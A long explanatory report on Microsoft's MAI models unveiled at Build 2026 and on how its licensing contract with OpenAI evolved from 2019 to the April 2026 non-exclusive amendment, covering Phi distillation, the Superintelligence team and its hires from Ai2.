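# Microsoft's MAI models at Build 2026 and its reduced dependence on OpenAI

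## Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, 2019 to 2024

On June 2, 2026, at Build, its annual developer conference, Microsoft announced seven AI models built by its Microsoft AI division. The models, named MAI after the division, handle reasoning, programming, images, transcription and speech. Microsoft had long relied on models from OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory behind ChatGPT, to run products such as its Copilot assistants. It had put about $13 billion into OpenAI and held a license to its technology that was exclusive until five weeks before the conference. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote in *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) that the work was "all about long term self-sufficiency for Microsoft and our partners". The work reversed Microsoft's 2019 decision to let another company build its most advanced AI.

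### What a license gives, and what it leaves out

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. The model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which token it produces next. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right token more likely. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model tries tasks, such as math problems, and the algorithm adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily to make reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

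Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. The student is often much smaller, so it costs less to run, and it gains a good part of the teacher's skill without anyone repeating the teacher's training.

Microsoft's license from OpenAI lay somewhere between training its own language model and renting one. A company that trains a model pays for chips, data, researchers and failed training runs. It then holds the weights, pays to run the model and decides what to train next. A company that rents a model sends text to the developer's servers through an API (a connection between programs), gets text back and pays by the token, but never has the weights. Under Microsoft's license, OpenAI trained and owned the models, and Microsoft had the use of the weights. Microsoft ran the models in its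 own data centers at its own expense, put them into its products and resold access to them, but it did not decide what OpenAI would build next or when.

A company that licenses only a model can serve it to customers for as long as the contract lasts and still be unable to train a successor. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025, OpenAI listed Microsoft's rights to models and products separately from its rights to research, meaning "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft had contractual rights to these methods, but the companies quarreled over whether OpenAI actually shared them.

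### The alliance takes shape

In 2019, OpenAI needed money for the computing power to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI (2019) described as a system able to master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. OpenAI thought that building a product to cover the cost would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would do its computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft (2019) announced that the two companies would also develop new supercomputing technology together. Suleyman, who joined Microsoft later, told Bloomberg (2025) that under the deal OpenAI would build AGI, and Microsoft would supply the chips and data centers in return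 for a license to the models.

Some details of the relationship became public only in May 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in a lawsuit brought against both companies by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported from the trial that Microsoft had given OpenAI discounts on computing from early on and expected promotional advantages in exchange. Nadella said other potential investors had declined to invest.

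In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive license to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on an Azure supercomputer custom-built for it. OpenAI (2020) described the deal as a license for Microsoft's own products and services, and promised that other developers could keep using GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, for which it had already received tens of thousands of applications. Competitors could therefore still send text to GPT-3 and build a business on the replies, but they could not license the underlying technology.

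Microsoft invested a further $2 billion in 2021, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023). On January 23, 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced a third investment. Microsoft (2023) described it only as "multibillion dollar"; Quartz puts it at $10 billion, which brings the total to about $13 billion. Azure remained the exclusive host for OpenAI's research, products and API, and OpenAI (2023) wrote that it trained all of its models there.

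By then OpenAI's models powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, and were built into Microsoft's design program, Microsoft Designer. Microsoft had announced that it would add ChatGPT to its search engine, Bing, and it sold other businesses direct access to the models through the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and Teams, followed later in 2023 and also used OpenAI's models.

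The arrangement looked like a very good investment. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. A footnote provided for that figure to rise 20 percent a year from 2025, which could roughly double it within four years. Nadella confirmed the numbers and added that the return could just as easily have been zero. OpenAI also paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and a Microsoft executive testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in total through the relationship.

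### What the contract forbade

Microsoft accepted limits on its own research in return for this access. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the contract barred the company from pursuing AGI and capped the size of the models it could train. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* attributes that end date to the Wall Street Journal, which cited people familiar with the contract. The companies lifted the restriction in 2025.

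The contract expressed the cap as an amount of computation. Goldman and Kahn explain the unit, FLOPS, as calculations per second, but that is the speed of a machine; what matters for a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations from start to finish. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

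By this rule, training a model of 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on the same text takes about 10²⁴, some 17 times as many. Under a fixed ceiling on operations, a developer can make a model larger only by training it on less text, and beyond a certain point the larger model performs worse. Meanwhile, leading laboratories were increasing both model size and the amount of training text. Goldman and Kahn give no figure for Microsoft's ceiling, so it is hard to judge how much it limited the company in any one year. Suleyman's complaint suggests that by 2024 it kept Microsoft from building models that could compete with the best.

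A 2019 clause in the companies' agreement allowed OpenAI's board to determine that OpenAI had reached AGI, which OpenAI defines for this purpose as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Sources differ on the consequences. The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, writes that OpenAI could then cut off Microsoft's access to its technology, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) describes only an end to exclusivity.

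The 2023 round added a financial test, "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found the company's AI capable of generating the maximum profits to which investors were entitled, even if OpenAI had not yet earned them. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion, the same number as in Smith's memo, which lends The Decoder's account some support. Microsoft kept a right to approve the method of calculation. Its position was still awkward, because it could not build a substitute for OpenAI's technology and OpenAI's board could one day weaken or end its rights to that technology.

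Even without the cap in its contract, Microsoft would have had to find the chips for its own AI work. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and that it had to divert scarce computing resources away from its own AI teams. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door".

### The Phi models

The language models Microsoft built in these years were small, chiefly a family named Phi. According to The Decoder, Microsoft began developing cheaper models, including Phi, after the failure of Arrakis, a more efficient OpenAI model that was supposed to save Microsoft money in products like the Bing chatbot. Small models cost less to run because a model with fewer parameters does less arithmetic for each token. They also fit easily under a cap on training computation.

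Microsoft distilled the Phi family of models from OpenAI's GPT-4 and later GPT-5, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Phi could therefore make customers' questions cheaper to answer without making Microsoft much less dependent on OpenAI. If OpenAI's models had become unavailable, the existing Phi models would have kept working, but Microsoft would have needed another model from which to distill the next ones. Distillation also gives engineers little practice in the harder task of developing that level of ability from raw text and trial and error. By 2026 Microsoft itself was arguing against distilling other developers' models, saying that the resulting model inherits the original's design choices and generalizes less easily.

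Phi did not displace OpenAI at the top of Microsoft's range either. In March 2025, *Microsoft creates in-house AI models it believes rival OpenAI's* (Day, 2025) still described Phi as a set of smaller models that Microsoft offered alongside those it resold from other companies.

### The board crisis and Suleyman's arrival

In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest the further $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM built its personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to a small supplier, Microsoft, which ended up with the better business. The email shows that Nadella was worried about his position in a deal he still meant to make. It is good evidence of that worry because he wrote it at the time and Musk's lawyers, not Microsoft's, put it before the court. The Next Web's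 *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* goes too far in treating the email as proof that Microsoft invested in order to survive. On the stand, Nadella described the deal as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and said he had wanted Microsoft to have access to the resulting intellectual property and to keep building its own knowledge.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and although Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company, Nadella testified that he had no advance notice of the firing and never got a clear explanation.

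Altman soon returned, and he and other insiders asked for Nadella's views on new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google Cloud, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. Microsoft's influence was informal, and Nadella pointed out that the board could have ignored him. OpenAI's board also had the power to declare AGI, which would change Microsoft's rights.

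Microsoft and OpenAI had become competitors as well as partners. ChatGPT had overshadowed Microsoft's own AI launches, and by March 2023 the two companies were pursuing the same business customers, according to The Decoder.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman to lead a new consumer AI unit that included Copilot. He had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and then the start-up Inflection. Several key Inflection researchers came with him, including Karén Simonyan. The Decoder presents the hire as an attempt to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI. Suleyman told Bloomberg that the chance for Microsoft to develop its own AI was "a big part" of why he joined, although Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still ruled out the most ambitious version of that work when he arrived.

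Suleyman's team also had trouble learning from the OpenAI models that Microsoft was entitled to use. He reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and took the matter to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. By this account, OpenAI shared information selectively, and Microsoft's engineers struggled to understand techniques such as chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out. The Decoder, citing The Information, published the account during a bitter contract negotiation, and it gives mainly Microsoft's side. It does fit with Microsoft's products, since the reasoning model that the company added to its Copilot products in February 2025 was OpenAI's o1.

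## 2025 to early April 2026: freedom to train large models and the first in-house releases

Microsoft gave OpenAI more freedom before it gained any. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. Day explained that OpenAI could now use a rival's servers if Microsoft did not want the business. Microsoft also let OpenAI build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure.

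The other main terms still ran until 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in Copilot and other products, OpenAI's API remained exclusive to Azure, and the companies continued to share revenue in both directions. After the change, Microsoft no longer had to build every data center OpenAI wanted, which mattered because it had diverted scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams. The contract still capped the size of the models those teams could train.

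### In-house models under the old contract

On March 7, 2025, Day reported that Microsoft was developing a family of models called MAI and had tried them out on parts of its Copilot assistants. It was developing reasoning models too. The Information, which broke the story earlier that day, reported that Microsoft had also tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI as possible backups for Copilot. One unnamed person familiar with the work told Day that recent test results put the MAI models in competition with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the text model that Microsoft released in August fell short of that level.

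Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025, according to a company data summary (Microsoft, 2025). The model was a modified version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The original avoided many questions on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft AI changed this through further training (post-training) on about 350,000 of its own multilingual examples, covering topics with reported biases, and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public dataset.

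The model card, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, describes a test on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, all on topics that the original model blocked. The card reports that 99.3 percent were "blocked", evidently a slip for "unblocked", since it presents the figure as a success. The modified model did about as well as the original on general reasoning. The project gave Microsoft AI practice in post-training a very large model, but DeepSeek had already done the pre-training. Few people seem to have wanted the model. OpenRouter is a service that connects users to many companies' models, and its listing, *MAI DS R1*, shows that no provider has run the model since December 12, 2025.

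MAI-1-preview was a more serious attempt. On August 28, 2025, Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* presented it as the division's first foundation model trained "end-to-end", with both pre-training and post-training done by Microsoft AI. The model is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. The rule of thumb for training computation counts only the parameters used for each token, called active parameters, so a developer working under a cap on computation can make such a model larger in total without using up the allowance as fast.

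Microsoft AI trained the model on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) compared this with the more than 100,000 that xAI used for Grok. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If the chips averaged 40 percent of that rate, 15,000 of them would do about 5 × 10²³ operations a day, enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a trillion tokens in roughly two days. The total also depends on how long the run lasted, which Microsoft AI did not disclose, so the chip count is not enough to work out how close the model came to the contract's limit.

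Microsoft put MAI-1-preview on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from competing models and vote for the better one. It ranked 13th among text models on the day of its release (Çelebi, 2025, *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*; Pedchenko, *Microsoft is testing an entirely proprietary AI model*). That ranking is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's position, reported by Albergotti, that its new models performed at the level of the world's top offerings. The test also suited the model, which Microsoft had designed to follow instructions and answer everyday questions, uses similar to those LMArena's visitors vote on.

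Suleyman argued that the model did well for the resources that went into it. He told Albergotti that training a model well increasingly meant choosing the right data and not wasting computation on tokens from which the model learned little. He also defended building models regardless of how this one ranked, saying that a company of Microsoft's size needed the "in-house expertise to create the strongest models in the world". His team was already working on successors, using data centers equipped with Nvidia's next-generation GB200 chips. He still hoped to deepen the partnership with OpenAI, and Microsoft AI planned to use MAI-1-preview only for certain text tasks in Copilot.

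Microsoft's speech and image models did better. MAI-Voice-1, which Microsoft AI released on the same day, turns text into speech and can produce a minute of audio in under a second on a single chip. Copilot Daily and Copilot's podcasts were already using it. In October, Microsoft introduced its first in-house image generator, MAI-Image-1, which reached ninth place on LMArena (Çıtak, 2025, *MAI-Image-1 marks Microsoft’s debut as a standalone AI image creator*).

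### The October 2025 agreement

On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2025) announced a new contract in a text they both published. Microsoft supported OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit. The main terms changed as follows.

| Subject | Before | October 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
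| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | 32.5 percent, leaving out recent funding rounds | About 27 percent, worth about $135 billion |
| License to models and products | Through 2030, subject to the AGI clause | Through 2032, including models made after AGI, with safety guardrails |
| Rights to research methods | Through 2030, subject to the AGI clause | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that happens sooner |
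| Exclusivity of the license and of Azure as host of the API | In force | In force until AGI |
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it |
| Supply of computing to OpenAI | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | Microsoft loses that right; OpenAI agrees to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services |
| OpenAI's revenue share | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payments spread over a longer time |
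| Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI | Forbidden | Allowed, alone or with other companies |

Several smaller clauses favored OpenAI. Microsoft's license no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI could develop products jointly with other companies, though any offered through an API had to run on Azure. It could also serve US national security customers on any cloud and release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria.

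GeekWire's *Microsoft secures 27% stake in OpenAI in new deal* describes concessions on both sides and puts Microsoft's total investment at $13.8 billion. On paper, the stake was worth nearly ten times that. Microsoft gave up a right to bid for OpenAI's future business, but it received a very large order in the Azure commitment, which made up for much of what it conceded.

The new expert panel addressed the weakest point in Microsoft's old position, because OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's license would continue after AGI, but Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its rights to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The announcement does not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply.

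Under the agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential methods, which it called "research", could end in 2030 or sooner. Model weights, architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models did not count as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to those. Copilot could therefore continue to use OpenAI's models after Microsoft's research rights ended.

A one-sentence clause freed Microsoft's own researchers by allowing the company to "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the old prohibition as a ban on building AGI with OpenAI's research. In an interview that VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches 3 new AI models* quotes, Suleyman described a broader ban, under which Microsoft could not pursue AGI or superintelligence independently at all. His account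 fits the new wording better, because under the narrower ban Microsoft would already have had the right that the clause grants.

One limit on computation remained. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the models would be subject to "compute thresholds". The companies did not publish the numbers, but described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day. The published terms did not apply these thresholds to models that Microsoft developed without OpenAI's technology. Microsoft therefore had a contractual reason, as well as a technical one, to keep OpenAI's methods and outputs out of its most ambitious models, though the thresholds were so high that the contractual reason may not have been pressing in 2025.

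### The Superintelligence team

Nine days after the agreement, on November 6, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. Goldman and Kahn reported that Microsoft had already recruited researchers for it from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told them that Microsoft AI had been working toward "self-sufficiency" for about a year. He said he now had "a best-of-both environment", in which Microsoft could pursue its own research and still use OpenAI's.

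Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance across all kinds of tasks. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) set out a narrower aim of building systems that "always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He wanted them to focus on particular problems and have real limits on their autonomy. He argued that nobody yet knows how to guarantee control over a system that keeps making itself smarter, and that more specialized systems would be easier to contain. He named AI companions, medicine and clean energy as three uses that inspired the team.

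His main example was MAI-DxO, a Microsoft orchestrator, which is a program that coordinates AI models through the steps of a diagnosis. It solved 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at most. Its success showed that Microsoft could build a valuable system on top of language models, which is a different skill from training a language model.

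It is hard to tell how much the "humanist" label restrained the team. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Suleyman accepted that Microsoft would have to give up some capability to keep people in control. In an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he also called himself and his colleagues "accelerationists" and said Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which was close to the danger his essay had described. Goldman and Kahn thought that, for now, the word "superintelligence" worked better as marketing than as science. Albergotti thought the safety concern was sincere but also commercially useful, because business customers want predictable software more than a superhuman intellect.

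Suleyman told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models, meaning models among the most capable in the world. Microsoft would need other companies' models until then.

### Claude comes to Copilot

OpenAI was no longer the only source of those models. On September 24, 2025, before the new contract, Microsoft (2025) had added two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Customers who opted in could use Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, a tool that writes reports from the web and a company's own files, and both models in Copilot Studio, where businesses build AI agents. OpenAI's models continued to power the rest of the assistant.

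The partnership grew on November 18, when Anthropic (2025) announced a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure. Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion. Customers of Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that sells access to models from Microsoft and other companies, would get access to Claude. Microsoft also committed to keeping Claude available in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio.

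Claude gave Microsoft some protection against trouble with OpenAI, but on weaker terms than it had with OpenAI. Neither announcement about Claude mentions a right for Microsoft to run the models itself, as it could with OpenAI's. At the September launch, Anthropic's models ran outside Microsoft-managed environments, under Anthropic's terms of service. By the end of 2025 Microsoft depended less on any one supplier, but it still relied on outside companies for the strongest models it used.

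### The March 2026 reorganization

On March 17, 2026, Microsoft relieved Suleyman of running Copilot so that he could concentrate on models. Nadella and Suleyman (2026) told employees in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* that Microsoft would combine consumer and business Copilot into one organization. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive who had run product and growth at Microsoft AI, would lead the Copilot experience and report to Nadella. Suleyman remained on the Copilot leadership team.

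Both memos tied the models to costs. Nadella wanted models that would help reduce the cost of goods sold (COGS), which for an AI service is largely the expense of running it. Suleyman promised "world class models for Microsoft over the next 5 years", which the company could tune for business customers. He also said Microsoft had settled his team's long-term plan for computing power.

The memos present the change as giving the model work higher priority. Reuters' *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push* (2026) also pointed to a problem with Copilot, which Microsoft was rushing to improve and get more people to use. These explanations can both be true, and in either case Suleyman's success at Microsoft now depended much more directly on whether his team could build a first-rate language model.

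### Researchers from the Allen Institute

A week later he gained a group that had built language models from start to finish. GeekWire reported in late March that Microsoft was hiring four leaders from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014.

Ali Farhadi, a computer vision specialist, had been Ai2's chief executive since July 2023. He had earlier co-founded Xnor.ai, which Apple bought for an estimated $200 million, and led machine learning work at Apple. Hanna Hajishirzi co-led OLMo, Ai2's family of language models, and a $152 million program to build open models for science. Ranjay Krishna led the development of Molmo, a family of models that handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. All three kept their professorships at the University of Washington.

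Sophie Lebrecht had been Ai2's chief operating officer. She holds a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience from Brown University and co-founded an AI company, Neon Labs. Suleyman credited her with scaling up Ai2's operations and its open-source work.

GeekWire later found that at least ten people had made the move. The other six it named were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, and it said the group included the core of the OLMo effort. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that they had joined the Superintelligence team and were working on its main mission and on post-training.

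Building OLMo was unusually good preparation for this work. Many developers that call a model open release only its weights, but Ai2 also releases the training data, code and evaluation tools so that outsiders can inspect and repeat each step. To do this, its staff had to assemble the data, run the training themselves and know what had gone into the model. They did so with far less money than the large companies spend. Distilling Phi from OpenAI's models had given Microsoft much less of this experience.

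Suleyman had another reason to value records of where data came from. He told VentureBeat that he and Nadella had discussed building "a clean lineage of models", trained on very clean data, and he criticized many open models for using data in inappropriate ways. Microsoft could already read what Ai2 had published about OLMo, but hiring Ai2 staff also brought in people who knew why they had made their choices and what had gone wrong.

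The researchers had reasons to leave Ai2 for Microsoft, which could offer far more computing power. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". People with knowledge of the situation said Ai2's main backer was also moving from annual funding to funding individual proposals, and was expected to favor practical applications over new open models. The first four hires became public only about ten weeks before Build, so the group had little time to influence the models Microsoft announced there.

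### Three models for developers, April 2, 2026

The Superintelligence team's first major release after the reorganization consisted of the speech-to-text model MAI-Transcribe-1, the voice model MAI-Voice-1 and the image generator MAI-Image-2 (Suleyman, 2026, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*). It did not include a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Only MAI-Transcribe-1 was new. GeekWire noted that Microsoft was making the other two broadly available to developers for the first time.

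Developers usually measure transcription by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

On FLEURS, a standard multilingual test, MAI-Transcribe-1 had an average word error rate of 3.8 percent across the 25 languages most used in Microsoft's products. VentureBeat reported that this was the lowest average of the models compared. By Microsoft's figures, it beat OpenAI's open Whisper-large-v3 in all 25 languages, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash in 22, and both OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 in 15. It came first outright in 11. It was therefore fair to call the model "the most accurate" on average, but a customer working in one language might do better with a competitor.

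Suleyman emphasized price as much as accuracy. Transcription started at $0.36 per hour of audio, speech at $22 per million characters, and images at $5 per million tokens of text input and $33 per million tokens of image output. He told VentureBeat that Microsoft had set out to be cheaper than the other large cloud companies. He also said that ten people had built the audio model, that the image team was even smaller, and that the transcription model needed half as many chips as the best competing models. Microsoft did not publish the chip counts behind that comparison.

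Microsoft was testing MAI-Transcribe-1 in Copilot's voice mode and in Teams, and had begun to introduce MAI-Image-2 in Bing and PowerPoint. MAI-Image-2 had reached the top three model families on the Arena.ai image leaderboard. Microsoft could plausibly replace a partner's models with its own for transcription and image generation in these products.

Microsoft was a long way from doing so for the general language model at the center of Copilot. VentureBeat observed that such a model takes far more data and computing power, and that Suleyman had no record of delivering one at Microsoft. In an interview for Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), he set himself a deadline of 2027 to reach the state of the art in text, images and audio. He told VentureBeat that the purpose was to let Microsoft be "completely independent" if it ever needed to be.

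Suleyman presented this as insurance rather than a break with OpenAI, saying at the April launch, "Nothing's changing with the OpenAI partnership." Microsoft and OpenAI had already said in a joint statement, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, that the October terms still stood. The companies rewrote the contract again later in April.

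## April 2026: the OpenAI license becomes non-exclusive

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement that ended Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's technology. It was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models through 2032 and stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products on any company's cloud, which mattered most for a deal it had already signed with Amazon, Microsoft's chief rival in cloud computing.

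### The Amazon deal

On February 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company. Amazon would provide $15 billion up front and the other $35 billion in later months, subject to conditions that the announcement does not list. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It also committed to using about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip.

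Two parts of the deal came close to areas covered by Microsoft's exclusive rights. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks). Amazon and OpenAI also agreed to develop a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents, which customers would use through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models.

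A stateless API keeps no record of earlier requests, so a developer has to resend the relevant history with each one. A stateful environment keeps that history, along with the agent's tools and access to data, so the agent can resume where it left off after an interruption or a wait for a person's approval.

The difference mattered legally because Azure was the exclusive host for stateless APIs to OpenAI's models, including any calls that came out of the work with Amazon, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft on the same day. OpenAI would also continue to host Frontier on Azure. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a runtime environment fell outside this exclusivity, so Amazon could host one.

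The distinction was narrow for a deal of this size. A language model does not retain earlier requests by itself; the software around it sends it the history at each step. An agent in Amazon's environment would therefore still make a long series of requests to an OpenAI model, each much like a stateless call. If those requests had to go to Azure, Amazon's product would depend on a competitor's data centers. If Amazon handled them itself, Microsoft could argue that OpenAI was selling its API on AWS under another name.

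In the February statement, Microsoft said it was excited to see what Amazon and OpenAI would build. By mid-March, the Financial Times reported, it was considering suing both companies. "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it," an unnamed insider told the newspaper, in a remark TechSpot repeated. Microsoft argued that all access to OpenAI's models had to go through Azure, according to Techzine. Its public reply was milder. *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (Carey, 2026) reports that a spokesperson simply quoted the joint statement's line about stateless APIs.

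Outlook Business' *Microsoft vs OpenAI* reported that Microsoft executives thought the deal violated the spirit of the contract, if not the letter, and that all three companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier's launch on AWS. If that describes the executives' view correctly, they were not sure of winning in court. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Microsoft did not sue.

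OpenAI had a broader commercial reason to want new terms. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in an April internal memo that the original partnership had limited the company's ability to reach business customers. A business that already keeps its data and software on AWS has good reason to prefer a model it can use there.

The Amazon dispute is the most likely cause of the amendment, because of its timing and because the new terms removed the exact right in dispute. Microsoft and OpenAI attributed the amendment to the "rapid pace of innovation" and did not mention Amazon when they announced it. Amazon later completed the full $50 billion investment for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to a July 31 Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. It is unknown whether the amendment met one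 of the conditions on the last $35 billion.

### The new terms

Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same short text, which lists the terms in five points.

Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, but it became non-exclusive immediately instead of remaining exclusive until AGI. OpenAI could now license its models to Amazon or Google without Microsoft's consent, while Microsoft could still use them in Copilot and sell access to them on Azure. Microsoft therefore lost the advantage of having models its competitors could not get.

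On an earnings call two days later, Nadella described the OpenAI license as royalty-free access to a frontier model, with all the intellectual property rights, until 2032, and added, "we fully plan to exploit it" (Microsoft, 2026). He said Microsoft was already building on OpenAI's technology to improve its products and lower their costs. For example, it had worked on matching the amount of reasoning in Copilot's Researcher tool to the complexity of the request.

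The April text covers only "models and products" and omits Microsoft's separate rights to OpenAI's research methods. Those rights may have continued unchanged, or the companies may have dropped them. The text also leaves unclear whether Microsoft may keep running the OpenAI models it already has after the license expires at the end of 2032.

OpenAI no longer has to host its API exclusively on Azure. It can serve all its products on any cloud, but it must release them on Azure first, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". The change most benefited OpenAI, Amazon, Google and customers who did not want to use Azure.

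Microsoft's head start could be worth a lot or almost nothing, because the companies did not disclose how long it lasts. A customer might switch clouds to get a new model three months early, but probably not to get it one day early. Foley paraphrases the exception as applying when Microsoft is unable or unwilling to support a product. That is probably the intended meaning, but the published text uses "and" instead of "or". Read literally, it would require OpenAI to wait for Azure even when Microsoft could support a product but had decided not to.

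Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resold on its cloud. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents this as what Microsoft received in exchange for giving up exclusivity. The companies did not publish the amount, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was a fair price. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors to think of OpenAI's technology as royalty-free, which affects how much Microsoft could save by training its own models.

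OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. The payments were previously set to last until an expert panel verified AGI, but they are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." In their February statement, the companies confirmed that the arrangement included revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If it still does, Microsoft will collect part of what OpenAI earns through Amazon.

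### Why the AGI condition mattered

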